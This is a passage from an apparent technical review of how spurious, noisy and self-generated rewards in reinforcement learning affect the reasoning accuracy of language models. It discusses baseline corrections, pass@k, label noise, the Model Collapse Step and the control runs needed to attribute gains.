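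Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, for using starting scores that were too low. According to Graphcore Research's summary of *Spurious Rewards*, the starting score should have been 64.3 percent, about 15 points higher. Measured from there, random rewards added 6.5 points and the format reward added nothing. This correction may understate the gains, because a better evaluation might also raise the trained models' scores. But the starting score did depend heavily on the prompt. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the original paper's team, adding irrelevant text to the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, almost as much as training on random rewards had added before the correction.

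### Making reachable solutions more frequent

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared pass@k before and after training with accurate rewards. The trained models did better with one sample per question, but the base models overtook them with many. They conclude that training mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach.

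An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose an untrained model solves each of ten problems in 5 percent of its attempts. Training raises this to 90 percent on eight problems and lowers it to zero on the other two. Pass@1 then rises from 5 to 72 percent. With 256 samples per problem, the untrained model almost certainly solves all ten, while the trained one solves only eight. The curves cross at about 32 samples.

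Raising the probability of a right answer from 5 to 90 percent on eight different problems takes a good deal of information about which answers are right, so this result does not show that the model learned nothing from the reward, although it is sometimes read that way. Pass@k measures whether training adds new ability, which is a separate question from whether the reward carries a correctness signal.

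Even on the first question, the evidence is mixed. Wen and colleagues found that the untrained model no longer caught up when they also required sound reasoning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, by Rahman, Shen and colleagues, reports that pass@16 usually rose along with single-sample accuracy, and takes this as a sign that training did more than close the gap between them. Two of its models, each trained on just eight science questions, show why that is hard to judge:

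| Model | Single-sample gain on MATH-500 | Pass@16 gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.3 points | 1.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.3 points | 19.0 points |

The first model's results fit the account of Yue, Chen and colleagues well. The second model's results seem to contradict it, but learning the answer format would also raise pass@16, because an unreadable answer fails however many times the model gives it. Shao and colleagues measured the second model at only 3 percent on MATH-500 before training, which suggests a format problem. Training on eight mathematics questions improved it by 32.1 points, no more than training on the science questions did. Sixteen samples are also too few to test a claim about hundreds of samples.

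### Two model families and three subjects

Rahman and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. They kept only questions that the model being trained had solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so that it could learn from each one. Each run made 496 updates, and using only one update per batch of samples largely rules out clipping as an explanation for the results.

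In the first experiment, Rahman and colleagues trained the models on eight questions with true labels and counted the steps until the training reward came within 1 percent of its maximum. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and Llama 3.2 3B took 55. At those points, the Qwen model's MATH-500 score had risen by 29.7 points and the Llama model's by 10.8. The Llama model learned the eight questions faster but gained less on new ones.

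In the second experiment, which used wrong labels taken from the model's own mistakes, Qwen models tolerated up to 70 percent wrong labels on mathematics and science. Llama models on the same subjects, and Qwen on graph puzzles, did clearly worse at 50 percent. With up to 30 percent wrong, most results stayed close to those with clean labels.

Rahman and colleagues describe the Qwen result as robustness to noise. It could also mean that much of the gain never depended on the labels, as with the random rewards. Their appendix supports this reading, since Qwen models still improved on new questions when almost every label was wrong. Good results with 70 percent wrong labels therefore aren't evidence that the model learned from the correct 30 percent. The Llama and graph-puzzle runs are more informative about the labels because label quality changed their results.

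The third experiment replaced the labels with either majority votes or self-certainty. Majority votes helped only the mathematics-specialised Qwen models, and self-certainty always led to collapse. In one science run that collapsed under majority voting, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to other questions.

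### Faithful reasoning, and how Llama learned

To explain the difference between models, Rahman and colleagues measured faithfulness, which they define as whether a solution's reasoning supports its own final answer. OpenAI's o3 labelled each solution aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. The sucrose solution would be misaligned. A solution can be aligned without being sound, for example if it makes an arithmetic mistake and reports the resulting number. The main measure was the share of solutions with right answers that were aligned.

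On mathematics, the Llama model had a much lower share of faithful solutions than the Qwen models. It also produced more varied solutions, so a lack of variety can't explain its poor results. The measure separated the models less well on science, where nearly all had high shares, and on graph puzzles, where Qwen and Llama had similar shares. To match the results on those tasks, Rahman and colleagues had to combine the two properties by counting how varied the faithful solutions were. Each measurement used only eight questions, with 16 samples per question. Other AI judges agreed with o3 fairly well (0.75 and 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement), but this check covered only a handful of outputs.

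The preparation that let the base version of Llama 3.2 3B learn from majority votes came from a larger experiment, in which Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on either full reasoning or final write-ups, each with and without further pretraining on mathematical text. They then tried all three kinds of reinforcement learning on each of the four versions.

| Preparation | Eight questions, true labels | Majority vote | 70% wrong labels |
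|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned model | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Final write-ups only | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Full reasoning | Modest gain | Modest gain | No clear gain |
| More pretraining, final write-ups only | No clear gain | No clear gain | Modest gain |
| More pretraining, full reasoning | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

Fine-tuning on full reasoning also made solutions more faithful and kept the reward rising for longer. This is good evidence that whether a weak reward helps depends on the starting model. It doesn't show that faithfulness is the cause, because the fine-tuning also taught the model to write much longer solutions and gave it nearly four times as many training tokens as the write-ups did.

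### The Model Collapse Step

Preparing and training a model to find out whether it can learn takes a lot of compute. He and colleagues propose a test that takes less and uses collapse. They train a model on its own majority votes and count the steps until fewer than 1 percent of responses receive the reward that true labels would give them. They call this count the Model Collapse Step. A model whose confident answers are usually right should take more steps to collapse.

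Seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families were tested with settings chosen to speed up collapse, and they lasted between 14 and 195 steps before collapsing. Models that lasted longer also gained more on AIME 2024 from ordinary training with true labels. How long a model lasted predicted its gain better than the difference between its pass@256 and pass@1 did. The test used about 1.2 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.7 billion for training all seven models with true labels.

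He and colleagues define the measure by comparing each reward with the true one, though they present it as needing no labels. A developer would need at least a small labelled sample, or a substitute such as the share of different questions that receive the same answer. The evidence also covers only seven models, and most of it could come from differences between model families. In both same-family pairs they compared, the larger model collapsed sooner, so the collapse step doesn't simply measure ability. The measure may help in choosing a model to train, but it can't separate the reward's contribution from the model's in a finished run.

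### Comparison runs for a claimed gain

Separating the two takes additional runs that use the same questions, settings and number of steps as the original. The following comparisons cover the rival explanations:

| Comparison | Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with its best prompt and a lenient answer reader | The gain disappears | Training taught the format or replaced a better prompt |
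| Random reward, with several seeds | As large a gain | No evidence that the reward's verdicts mattered |
| | A clearly smaller gain | The difference estimates what the verdicts added |
| True labels | About the same gain, with random rewards far behind | The reward supplied most of the useful signal |
| | About the same gain, with random rewards close too | The test can't tell good rewards from bad ones |
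| Second model family | No gain | The result depends on something particular to the first model |
| Questions written after the model's training data | No gain | Memory may explain the original result |
| Pass@k with many samples | Flat while pass@1 rises | Training made reachable answers more frequent |
| | Rises too, with format ruled out | The model solves problems that it practically never solved before |

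Pass@k needs questions with free-form answers, because on a question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a 99 percent chance of picking the right one at least once in 16 attempts.

The random and true-label runs together give a rough estimate of the reward's contribution:

$$\text{share of the signal recovered} = \frac{\text{gain with the reward} - \text{gain with random reward}}{\text{gain with true labels} - \text{gain with random reward}}$$

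For majority voting in the first table, this estimate is (27.1 − 21.4)/(29.1 − 21.4), or 74 percent. But the same formula gives 35 percent for the wrong labels, although they never rewarded a right answer. Shao and colleagues suggest that this is because many wrong labels are close to the truth and because a response must contain a readable answer to match any label. A random reward doesn't encourage readable answers, so it isn't a complete control. A wrong-label run helps show how much of the estimate comes from such side effects.

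A reward can be informative even if a random reward does equally well. For example, a majority vote can have a high Youden's index on a model that only needed to use more code. The index shows whether the reward carried information about correctness, but comparison runs are needed to tell whether that information affected the result.

### Applying the comparisons to TTRL

Zuo and colleagues reported that training on majority votes over the test questions raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500. A good prompt brings the model to about 64 percent without this training, so prompting alone could account for nearly half of the gain. The comparison is rough because the evaluation settings differ.

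They compared majority votes with true labels for this model and benchmark, and the two accuracy curves were close together. But random rewards also produce much of the true-label gain on this benchmark, so the result is weak evidence that the votes supplied a correctness signal. Their paper reports no random-reward run. The nearest substitute is the experiment by Shao and colleagues, which used the same model but different training questions and votes that stayed fixed. The comparison by Du and colleagues is more useful because it used separate training problems. Majority votes gave Qwen3-8B-Base about 60 percent of the true-label gain and Llama 3.2 3B about 12 percent, but without a random-reward run we can't correct these percentages for the gain any reward would have produced.

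Evidence from other model families conflicts. Zuo and colleagues report gains of 5 to 18 points on MATH-500 for several Llama and Mistral models. When Shao and colleagues ran the method on ten models, it worked on Qwen models but often gave no gain on the others. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.6 percent in one paper and 36.8 percent in the other, so differences in evaluation prompts and settings may explain part of the disagreement.

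Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks it hadn't trained on, but these came from the same group of older tests. The model could complete many of the AMC and AIME 2024 questions from memory, so a test on newer questions would be more convincing.

Zuo and colleagues do not report pass@k for large k. He and colleagues compared the trained model's average accuracy, 68.1 percent, with a majority vote over 1,024 samples from the untrained model, which reached 50.8 percent. (Their text gives the benchmark as AIME 2024, but the trained scores match Zuo and colleagues' AMC results.) He and colleagues conclude that the trained model solves a broader range of problems. The comparison shows that the trained model beat the original vote, but a correct answer can lose the vote and still appear many times among the 1,024 samples. To show that the trained model solves new problems, they would have to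 count the questions on which none of the untrained model's samples was right.
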